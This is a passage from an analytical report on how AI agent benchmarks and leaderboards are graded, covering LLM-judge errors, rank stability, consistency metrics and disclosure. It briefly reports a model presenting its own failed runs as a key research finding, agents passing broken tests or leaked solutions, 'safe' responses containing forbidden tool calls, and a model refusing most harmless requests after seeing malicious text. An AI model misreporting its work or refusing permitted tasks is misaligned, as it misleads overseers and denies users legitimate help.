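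Some grading faults favor particular agents. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluator METR that instructed agents to reach a stated score, although the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Models that ignored the target therefore did better than models that followed the instructions and failed. Wrongful failures may also be common. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of OSWorld in which about one in six failed runs should have passed.

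Some steps also matter even when they don't show in the result. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent requires the agent to call the tool that verifies the customer's identity, because the finished refund looks the same whether or not the agent checked. Outcome scoring is therefore most convincing for work like fixing bugs in a test copy of a program, where clumsy steps waste time but harm nobody.

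### Errors that a judge adds

Most finer scores need an LLM judge, which can make strange mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly flagged a sentence about term and renewal as the main violation in a document. The judge failed it for not flagging a fragment of punctuation. Another judge failed an agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

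Letting the judge inspect the agent's work doesn't always help. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges examined the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One had also seen a false note from a supposed expert. It deferred to the note and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave 0.99.

Finer checks can be accurate when the designers write down exactly what they require. According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), the Gaia2 benchmark compares each run with a human-written graph of required actions, including their order and timing, without using a language model. Against 450 hand-labeled runs, this check had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. On another benchmark, PHMForge, an LLM judge's agreement score was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts. However, the Gaia2 method's accuracy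 depends on specifying the path in advance, so it suits tasks where the order of actions matters.

For rankings, the main danger is a judge whose errors differ between agents. Ameur and colleagues report that, on the web-agent data from AgentRewardBench, correcting one agent's success rate using the judge's error rates on all the other agents gave results anywhere from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding from tau2-bench, where judges tended to favor the agent with the lower reward when two agents were close. Recalibrating the judges on some agents didn't fix their errors on others.

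### How well judges recover a human ranking

Wang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They collected 931 runs by four models on 289 tasks from six Android benchmarks. Nine graduate students labeled the runs as successes or failures, with two to four students labeling each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Wang and colleagues then combined six judging methods with five language models to make 30 judges, and compared each judge's verdicts with the human labels.

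The judges were right on 76.4% to 90.9% of runs. To see how these errors affect rankings, Wang and colleagues ranked 24 "agents" by success rate, first using human labels and then using each judge's labels. The Spearman correlation between the human-label ranking and each judge's ranking, measured on the same scale as Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. The last column below shows the average error in an agent's success rate, in percentage points.

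| Judging method and model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| AgentRewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 0.97 | 4.0 |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 0.92 | 17.3 |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 0.69 | 14.8 |
| A3 (final screen only), GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 0.77 | 14.2 |

The third and fourth judges are about equally accurate, but the SPA-Bench judge with Qwen ranks the agents much better. It recognizes 98% of the real successes but also passes many failures, which inflates most agents' scores and so largely preserves their order. The AndroidArena judge with Claude misses a third of the real successes, and evidently misses more for some agents than for others. Yet its precision is 91.1%, higher than all but two of the other judges. Across the 30 judges, precision did not correlate with ranking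 accuracy, whereas F1, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.90. Choosing a judge for its precision alone could easily lead to a poor ranking.

A correlation of 0.97 across the 24 agents is weaker grounds for trusting a leaderboard than it seems, because the agents are four models, each counted once per benchmark. Their success rates run from 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini on AndroidArena. The correlation is therefore high partly because a judge's scores reflect which benchmarks are easier, and that doesn't help someone comparing models on a single benchmark.

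Adding up the human labels by model gives 78% for GPT-5-mini, 53% for UI-TARS, 39% for Llama 3.3 and 36% for Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-5-mini leads on all six benchmarks, so a good judge should easily rank it first. The gap between Llama and Qwen is too small to rank them reliably with this many runs, even using the human labels.

The choice of model also affects the kind of mistake a judge makes. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were real successes that the judges rejected, often because they relied mainly on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges accepted.

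The judges in this study assessed only whether the agent succeeded. Scoring the quality of an agent's process is probably harder, so these figures likely overstate how accurately a judge can do it.

### A ranking that hardly moves

FinTrace does grade the process. Cao, Li and colleagues gave 13 models 800 financial questions and access to 247 data tools, and scored each run on nine measures. Three are calculated: whether the agent chose the same tools as a reference run, took more turns, and repeated calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the other six from 1 to 5, including relevance, logical order, use of the retrieved data and factual correctness. The overall score is the unweighted average of all nine after rescaling.

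FinTrace's "pass rate" is the average rating for factual correctness. GPT-5.4 comes first on it but third overall:

| | Correctness, Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Overall | Correctness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.65 | 0.788 | 1.93 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.65 | 0.750 | 1.94 | 0.731 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.00 | 0.737 | 2.60 | 0.734 |

Cao, Li and colleagues tested whether the overall ranking depends on how the measures are weighted. They dropped each measure in turn, gave groups of measures equal weight, and replaced the average with the median. Kendall's tau with the published ranking never fell below 0.974. The 13 models form 78 pairs, so at most one pair changed order in any test.

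This shows that the weights don't matter much, but it can't show that the ranking is right. Suppose agent *i* has a true quality *q*, every measure has the same error *b* for that agent, and each measure *j* adds some error *e* of its own. Whatever the weights *w*, as long as they sum to 1, the overall score is

Σⱼ wⱼ(qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ) = qᵢ + bᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼeᵢⱼ

Changing the weights changes only the last term. If a judge likes one agent's style and adds 0.1 to every score it gives that agent, the agent keeps the extra 0.1 under every weighting.

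FinTrace's measures could share errors from the judge, which supplies six of the nine, or from the reference runs. Those runs come from Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the top four models in the ranking. Experts reviewed and corrected them, but a model that works in the same style may still have an advantage. Scoring each model against references that exclude its own runs would help check for this.

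Using a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a better test than changing the weights because it could give different scores from the first. The two judges' overall rankings were reassuringly similar, with a tau of 0.949. The only change near the top was that GPT-5.4 narrowly passed Sonnet 4.6, the model that had served as the first judge. But the second judge also widened GPT-5.4's lead over Opus in correctness from 0.35 to 0.67, so a user who mainly wants correct answers has more reason to choose GPT-5.4 than the overall ranking suggests.

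The weighting test is also limited because none of its alternative weightings gives correctness more than a sixth of the total. It therefore leaves out the most important disagreement, between a ranking based mainly on results and one based mainly on process. Dropping correctness entirely leaves all 13 models in the same order, but ranking by correctness alone reverses 12 of the 78 pairs (a tau of about 0.67).

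The human check doesn't settle any of this, although human reviewers could settle some of it. Six annotators scored 90 runs by three models without knowing which model had produced them, but a different pair scored each model, so a gap between two models could come from one pair being stricter. The pairs' averages put GPT-5.4 ahead of Qwen3.5-397B, yet one annotator gave GPT-5.4's answers an average of 2.4 and another gave Qwen3.5-397B's answers 2.9. The check also left out both Claude models, so it provides no evidence on whether Opus should rank above GPT-5.4.

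### Changing the question or the menu

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on what the evaluator asks and how. It tested eight models on 1,342 short written cases. In some, the model chose what an agent should do next: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. In others, the model identified the mistake in a short record of a run. A third group tested whether a model would still carry out a harmless request after malicious text appeared in a document or tool result. The table shows four of the models, with ranks out of eight in parentheses.

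| Model | Next action | Type of mistake, labels listed | Type of mistake, no list | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.946 (1) | 0.950 (1) | 0.569 (3) | 0.279 (7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.909 (3) | 0.818 (7) | 0.615 (1) | 0.984 (1) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.870 (6) | 0.943 (2) | 0.542 (6) | 0.953 (2) |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.858 (7) | 0.905 (4) | 0.537 (8) | 0.078 (8) |

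Haiku usually chose the right next action but refused most harmless requests once it had seen the malicious text. Across all eight models, the rankings by next action and by response to harmless requests have a Kendall's tau of only 0.07.

The third and fourth columns come from the same records. When the prompt listed the possible mistakes, models matched the official label 69% to 95% of the time. When they had to describe the mistake in their own words, agreement fell by 15 to 40 points, and GPT-5.4-mini rose from seventh to first. Some of the accuracy in the third column may therefore come from giving the model a list of what to look for.

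Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn readers not to treat these numbers as a ranking of real agents. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the cases and the official labels, and no human checked a sample. A simple text-matching rule, with Haiku as a backup, turned the free descriptions into labels, and nobody validated that step either. Without the list of labels, all eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.62, so their order is weak evidence. Still, anyone who uses a judge to classify agents' mistakes could easily repeat the comparison by removing the list and checking whether the ranking changes.

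### Finding the step that went wrong

A process score is more useful if it identifies which step caused a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the critical error as the earliest step where a correct action, followed by a correct continuation, would have turned the failure into a success. If an agent misreads a file at step 5 and edits the wrong function at step 20, the critical error is at step 5.

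Models often miss the exact step where a run went wrong. *FALAT* (2026) reports that the best model working alone, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 38.8% of one group of failed runs and 18.9% of a harder group. Methods that trace how steps depend on one another do better. *DeFA* (2026) reaches 52.7% on the Who&When benchmark and 80.3% on the Pro benchmark, but only 17.2% on the longest Who&When runs, which have 33 to 130 steps. *RecordRoute* (2026), a system trained on labeled failures, has the highest recent figure, 90.86%. These studies use different runs, so the figures don't measure progress on one fixed test.

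In coding runs, *TrajAudit* (2026) found 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. When it was wrong, it named a step after the actual error in 81% of cases, and its average miss was 14.5 steps late. A bad plan often looks reasonable until something breaks, so a score based on such a method could reflect the visible symptom rather than the bad decision that caused it.

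An error of one step hardly matters for a ranking, though a delay of 14 steps might. In AgentAtlas, models named the exact step only 9% to 15% of the time but came within one step 77% to 94% of the time. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that the mismatch arose because the models' step numbering differed from the labels'.

These tests also leave out successful runs, which have no critical error by this definition, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge can recognize a lucky success.

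### Tests a finer score should pass

When a finer score and a pass rate disagree about two agents, the evidence above suggests five checks before believing the finer score:

1. **An agent that does almost nothing should score near the bottom.** FinTrace's overall score meets this test, but its efficiency measures don't.
2. **People who don't know which agent they are grading should agree with the order.** The same people should grade both agents, and the agents should be the two in dispute.
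3. **The judge's errors should be too small to explain the reversal.** Evaluators need to measure them for each agent separately, counting both wrongful passes and wrongful failures.
4. **The order should survive a different judge, a reworded prompt and new reference runs.** New weights are worth trying too, including some that give most of the weight to the result.
5. **The change should be larger than chance would produce.** Repeated runs give one comparison, and deleting passes at random gives another.

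None of the scores in this report has passed all five checks. The rule-based gate that put Kimi ahead of Mistral comes closest, but nobody tried a second judge or measured how many violations the first one missed. A score that hasn't passed these checks can still help a developer find faults, but it isn't a good enough reason to choose the agent with the lower pass rate.

Passing all five would show that the score is a sound measurement, but users might still care more about something else. To find out, researchers could give the same new tasks to pairs of agents that the two scores rank in opposite orders. For coding agents, project maintainers would review the patches without knowing which agent wrote them and record which ones they accept and how long the repairs take. The researchers would choose the main measure in advance, and it would not depend on the benchmark's tests or the LLM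 judge.

The number of tasks is manageable. Suppose the maintainers accept only one of the two agents' patches on 30% of tasks, and one agent's true acceptance rate is 10 points higher. An 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30 / 0.10² ≈ 235 tasks.

One pair would show only which of those two agents is better, so researchers would need many pairs to compare the scoring methods. Suppose they had 20 independent pairs that the two methods ranked differently, each with a clear winner. If the finer score were no better than a coin toss, it would rank the winner higher in about 10 pairs. Doing so in at least 15 would be significant evidence for preferring the finer score when the two methods disagree, and 5 or fewer would be significant evidence for preferring the pass rate. The result could also depend on how researchers decide which agent is better. For example,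 the pass rate might predict which agent gets more patches accepted, while the process score predicts which one leaves less to repair.

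## Which ranking predicts performance in use, and what a leaderboard should publish

An employer can find out which agent suits its work by giving the agents some of that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But when Epoch graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

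### Grading models on an employer's own tasks

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round that Epoch ran in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centers and designing research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

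The previous versions of the two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements in that round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report like that can get partial credit on a list of requirements even though its main finding is wrong.

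In November, none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard on any task, so a strict pass rate would have tied them all at zero. The 17-point gap exists only because Epoch gave partial credit. The gap suggests that Fable 5.2's work would need less repair, but Epoch would still have to repair it.

The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the November round had 11 tasks too, with one attempt at each, the gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences were below about 25 points. Making a chart and writing a research plan are very different tasks, so the differences could easily vary more than that.

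Epoch's choice of tasks also affects how models compare. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually succeeds on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping the task makes sense for tracking what people still have to do. But in a comparison of models, dropping a task that one model has mastered takes points from that model and none from a rival that fails it.

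### Realistic tests with different winners

A possible explanation for the disagreement is that the index includes subjects that hardly matter for Epoch's work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject for the earlier versions:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering benchmarks | 164 | 167 |
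| Epoch's own tasks, October | 65% | 65% |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks. Epoch's tasks involve coding and data analysis, so the software score may predict performance on them better than the whole index does, but two models aren't enough to test this.

A second realistic test supports the opposite conclusion. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks, developed with 14 specialist data suppliers, in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch chose tasks that its own staff do. Neither choice is a mistake, but the two tests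 estimate different quantities, and a law firm has little reason to rely on either average.

The law firm would want the scores on legal tasks alone. But 206 tasks in 11 fields is only about 19 per field if they are evenly divided. With pass/fail scoring, a score of 50% on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points. The scores most relevant to a particular user are therefore the least precise. GPT-6.2 Astra's weakness in software engineering is more believable than most single-field results because Lee found a similar weakness in the previous version using other benchmarks.

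Scores on realistic tasks also may not reflect performance in use. OpenAI's GDPval took hundreds of experts to build and covers a wide range of jobs. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. When that benchmark came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects.

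Newer results, obtained with stronger scaffolds, are higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates of 15.8% for Fable 5 (38 of the benchmark's 240 projects), 8.3% for Opus 4.8 (20) and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (15). If the results are independent, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.5 standard errors, while Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is less than one.

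A test can badly overstate how much work agents can do and still rank them correctly, as long as it overstates by about the same amount for each agent. That error is acceptable to someone choosing between two agents, but not to someone deciding whether to replace a freelancer with one.

### Public scores and hidden tasks

Leaderboards can also mislead because developers tune their agents to the tasks they can see. Competition organizers guard against this by ranking the final entries on hidden tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares public and hidden scores from a 149-team competition on industrial maintenance tasks. In the planning track, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.04). In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 (p = 0.71), and one team moved eight places between the public and hidden rankings.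 The paper concludes that public execution scores are "essentially uninformative" about hidden performance.

That conclusion is too strong. The p-values imply that each correlation comes from only about 11 teams. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the execution track runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5, so the public score could still be moderately useful there. The interval for the planning track runs from just above 0 to about 0.9. Even the difference between the tracks could be due to chance.

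Low agreement doesn't prove that teams overfitted, either. Close competitors would change places on a hidden test even if no team had tuned to the public tasks. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified would probably change places on a new set of tasks, too. To measure overfitting, organizers could also score agents on a second hidden set, with tasks drawn the same way as the public ones. If scores on the two hidden sets match each other much better than either matches the public scores, tuning is the more likely cause.

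The competition is still a good reason to use hidden tasks, since a public score that might predict almost nothing is a poor basis for a prize. It gives less reason to trust the ranking on those tasks, which may be just as noisy as the public one.

### Succeeding every time

An agent in daily use gets the same kind of request again and again, and many users care whether it succeeds every time. As the steady and erratic agents in the first section showed, the pass rate (pass^1) can put two agents in the wrong order for those users. The effect grows with the number of attempts. Here the steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks, and the erratic one has a 60% chance on every task:

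| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% chance on every task | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

The erratic agent trails by 37 points when all four attempts must succeed but leads by 47 when one success is enough, so a programmer who can keep whichever patch works should prefer it. A company that lets an agent issue refunds would do better with the steady agent, and could send the half of the requests that agent fails to people once it had identified them.

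Real leaderboards may contain reversals like this. Mazaheri and Mazaheri list one on tau-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5 change order between pass^1 and pass^4. They took it from a snapshot of a live leaderboard and warn that the values need checking. Their summary lists 0.70 for pass^1 and 0.56 for pass^4, but they don't give separate figures for the two models.

Two agents can swap ranks between pass^1 and pass^4, because an agent with a pass^1 of 0.70 can have a pass^4 anywhere from 0.24, if every task is equally hard for it, to 0.70, if it always solves the same tasks. But a measured swap may be due to chance. Tau-bench's airline set has 50 tasks, and with four attempts at each, a pass^4 of 0.56 has a standard error of about 7 points. Readers therefore need the actual scores, and probably results on more tasks, before relying on a swap between two closely matched models.

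Leaderboards that already repeat their tasks could report consistency without extra runs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Assuming three runs per task, the unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures. The other two fell on either one task or two, so Fable 5.1 passed all three runs on 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks, a pass^3 of 86% or 90%. Claude Opus 5 also passed 58 runs, but its pass^3 could differ. A table of results by task would give the exact pass^3 for both models.

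### What developers disclose

To use a score well, a reader needs to know which tasks, grader and scaffold produced it. Model developers publish such details in model cards, the documents that accompany a release. Dong and colleagues examined 57 cards from 2024 to 2026 for flagship models from seven labs. They counted a result as comparable with the previous flagship's if the lab had used the same benchmark, version, subset and testing software for both. Only a third of the agent results in a card qualified, and for the rest, a higher score could reflect a better model or a different test.

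Some of this turnover is justified. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked solutions, and the last flagship card to report that benchmark appeared in April. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes what happened to it.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI had five engineers review each of the public tasks it had flagged. It concluded that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its five-month-old recommendation of the benchmark.

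Those figures make part of the top score suspect. Even if the agent that scored 80.3% solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. It may have passed lax tests, guessed unstated requirements or remembered the solutions. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. Other researchers therefore can't use those verdicts to remove the broken tasks and see which agents fall in the ranking.

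Developers disclose some doubts about benchmark scores in footnotes. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 marks its SWE-Bench Pro score with a warning about memorization, and Anthropic's release of Opus 4.7 has a similar note. Developers disclose much less about their internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, but gave no results for other companies' models and no description of the tasks, so these scores can't be used to rank models across companies.

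Missing information is common in research software too. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited how 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models handle runs that crash, judges that fail and answers the software can't read. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without a visible count, while 11 included them in the score. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20, it scores 60% when crashes count as failures and 75% when the software drops them. That difference is more than enough to reorder most leaderboards.

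Other reviewers have run into the same lack of information. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch recently graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, but couldn't judge four more because their developers hadn't disclosed enough.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri instead rated how well 15 agent benchmarks cover six qualities, on a scale from 0 to 2. Nine got full marks for testing tool use, three for diagnosing mistakes in a trajectory, and none for efficiency. The ratings are their own judgments, and the efficiency result depends on which benchmarks they included. Their text lists OSWorld-Human, which measures efficiency directly, among the 15, but their ratings table omits it. Under OSWorld-Human's strict step count, a score of 42.5% falls to 17.4%.

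### What each proposal would have caught

Researchers have proposed several remedies, and the known errors show what each one is good for.

Masters and colleagues want every published score to come with a *rollout card* ("rollout" is another word for a run). The card contains the full record of each run, including actions, tool results, timing and failures. It also gives the rule used to score the runs and lists everything that rule left out. With this record, anyone can apply a different rule without paying to run the agents again.

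Masters and colleagues rescored saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the scoring rule moved scores by up to 20.9 points. On tau-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks under different graders. On MLE-bench, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. In a separate set of tool-safety records, 20.6% of the responses that the original study had certified as safe contained forbidden tool calls, even though their final text was acceptable.

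Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail would list who reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the developers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks.

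The two proposals solve different problems. A complete record of a run can't tell a reader that the test was unfair, and a careful review of the tasks can't reveal that the grader never ran. The table compares them with the other main proposals:

| Proposal | An error it would have exposed | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published run records | The episodes that HAL scored as 0 without grading | Solutions that a model memorized |
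| Audit trail for the tasks | SWE-bench tests that require an unstated function name | A crash or logging fault in one agent's runs |
| Tiers | A SWE-bench Verified leader that is ahead by two tasks | A grader that favors one agent |
| Graded scores | A tenfold difference in speed between runs that all pass | Rule-breaking that leaves a correct result |
| Cost as a separate column | Two agents with equal pass rates and very different bills | Model calls that the software counted twice |

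Cost is the easiest addition to justify, because it often separates agents that accuracy can't. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each passed 58 of 63 runs, but the full set cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5. Fable 5.1 was also faster, with a median run of 5.4 minutes compared with 9.7 for Opus 5. A user with similar tasks therefore has a clear reason to prefer Fable 5.1.

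Per-token prices are a poor substitute for measured costs. Dong and colleagues could compare the cost of four of the tied leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agents' median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token. But measured costs are wrong when the logs are wrong. Many of the costs on HAL's leaderboard were double the true figure. Publishing the usage records beside the totals lets readers find such mistakes.

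Tiers would correct the most common misreading of a leaderboard, that first place means best. They could also make inaccurate scores look more trustworthy, because a statistical test cannot distinguish a wrongly recorded failure from a real one. Leaderboard operators should check that verdicts are correct before calculating tiers.

Graded scores can also become hard to compare when the benchmark changes. Dong and colleagues propose fixing and dating each task's baseline and reference result so that scores from different versions remain comparable. They would use language models to help write the graders but not to score the runs. Scoring without a model avoids the judge errors that affect process scores, but it limits the method to tasks with measurable results.

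None of these proposals would settle whether a user should follow Epoch's hand grading or GDPx. Scores by field would help if each field has enough tasks. They would have shown that a model could lead overall and still be a poor choice for programming.

### What finer evaluation costs

Finer evaluation takes more resources, mostly skilled labor. Hong and colleagues say that grading Epoch's tasks takes more work than running most standard benchmarks, and Epoch has to repeat that work for each new model. Automatic grading moves much of the work to when the benchmark is built. Dong and colleagues say that OSWorld's developers put twice as much effort per task into the grader as into the task itself.

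Running the agents is expensive too. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Measuring pass^4 takes at least four runs of every task, so a leaderboard that now runs each task once would pay at least four times as much to run the agents.

Saving the records is cheap by comparison and avoids much of the later expense. Liu regraded HAL's missing episodes from its logs without running any agents. Dong and colleagues had to pay for new runs because the released logs mostly lacked the measurements they needed.

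Publishing full records of successful runs also exposes solutions that future models may train on. This would worsen the leakage that helped end SWE-bench Verified. Rollout cards allow developers to redact a record or restrict access to it, as long as they say so. A sensible compromise is to publish the verdicts, failure counts and costs for every run immediately, give auditors the full trajectories, and release the trajectories to everyone when the benchmark is retired.

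A buyer can keep the cost down by using public leaderboards to choose a few candidates and grading only those by hand on its own work. Even then, 11 tasks are too few for close decisions. If the task-by-task differences between two agents have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² = 49 tasks.
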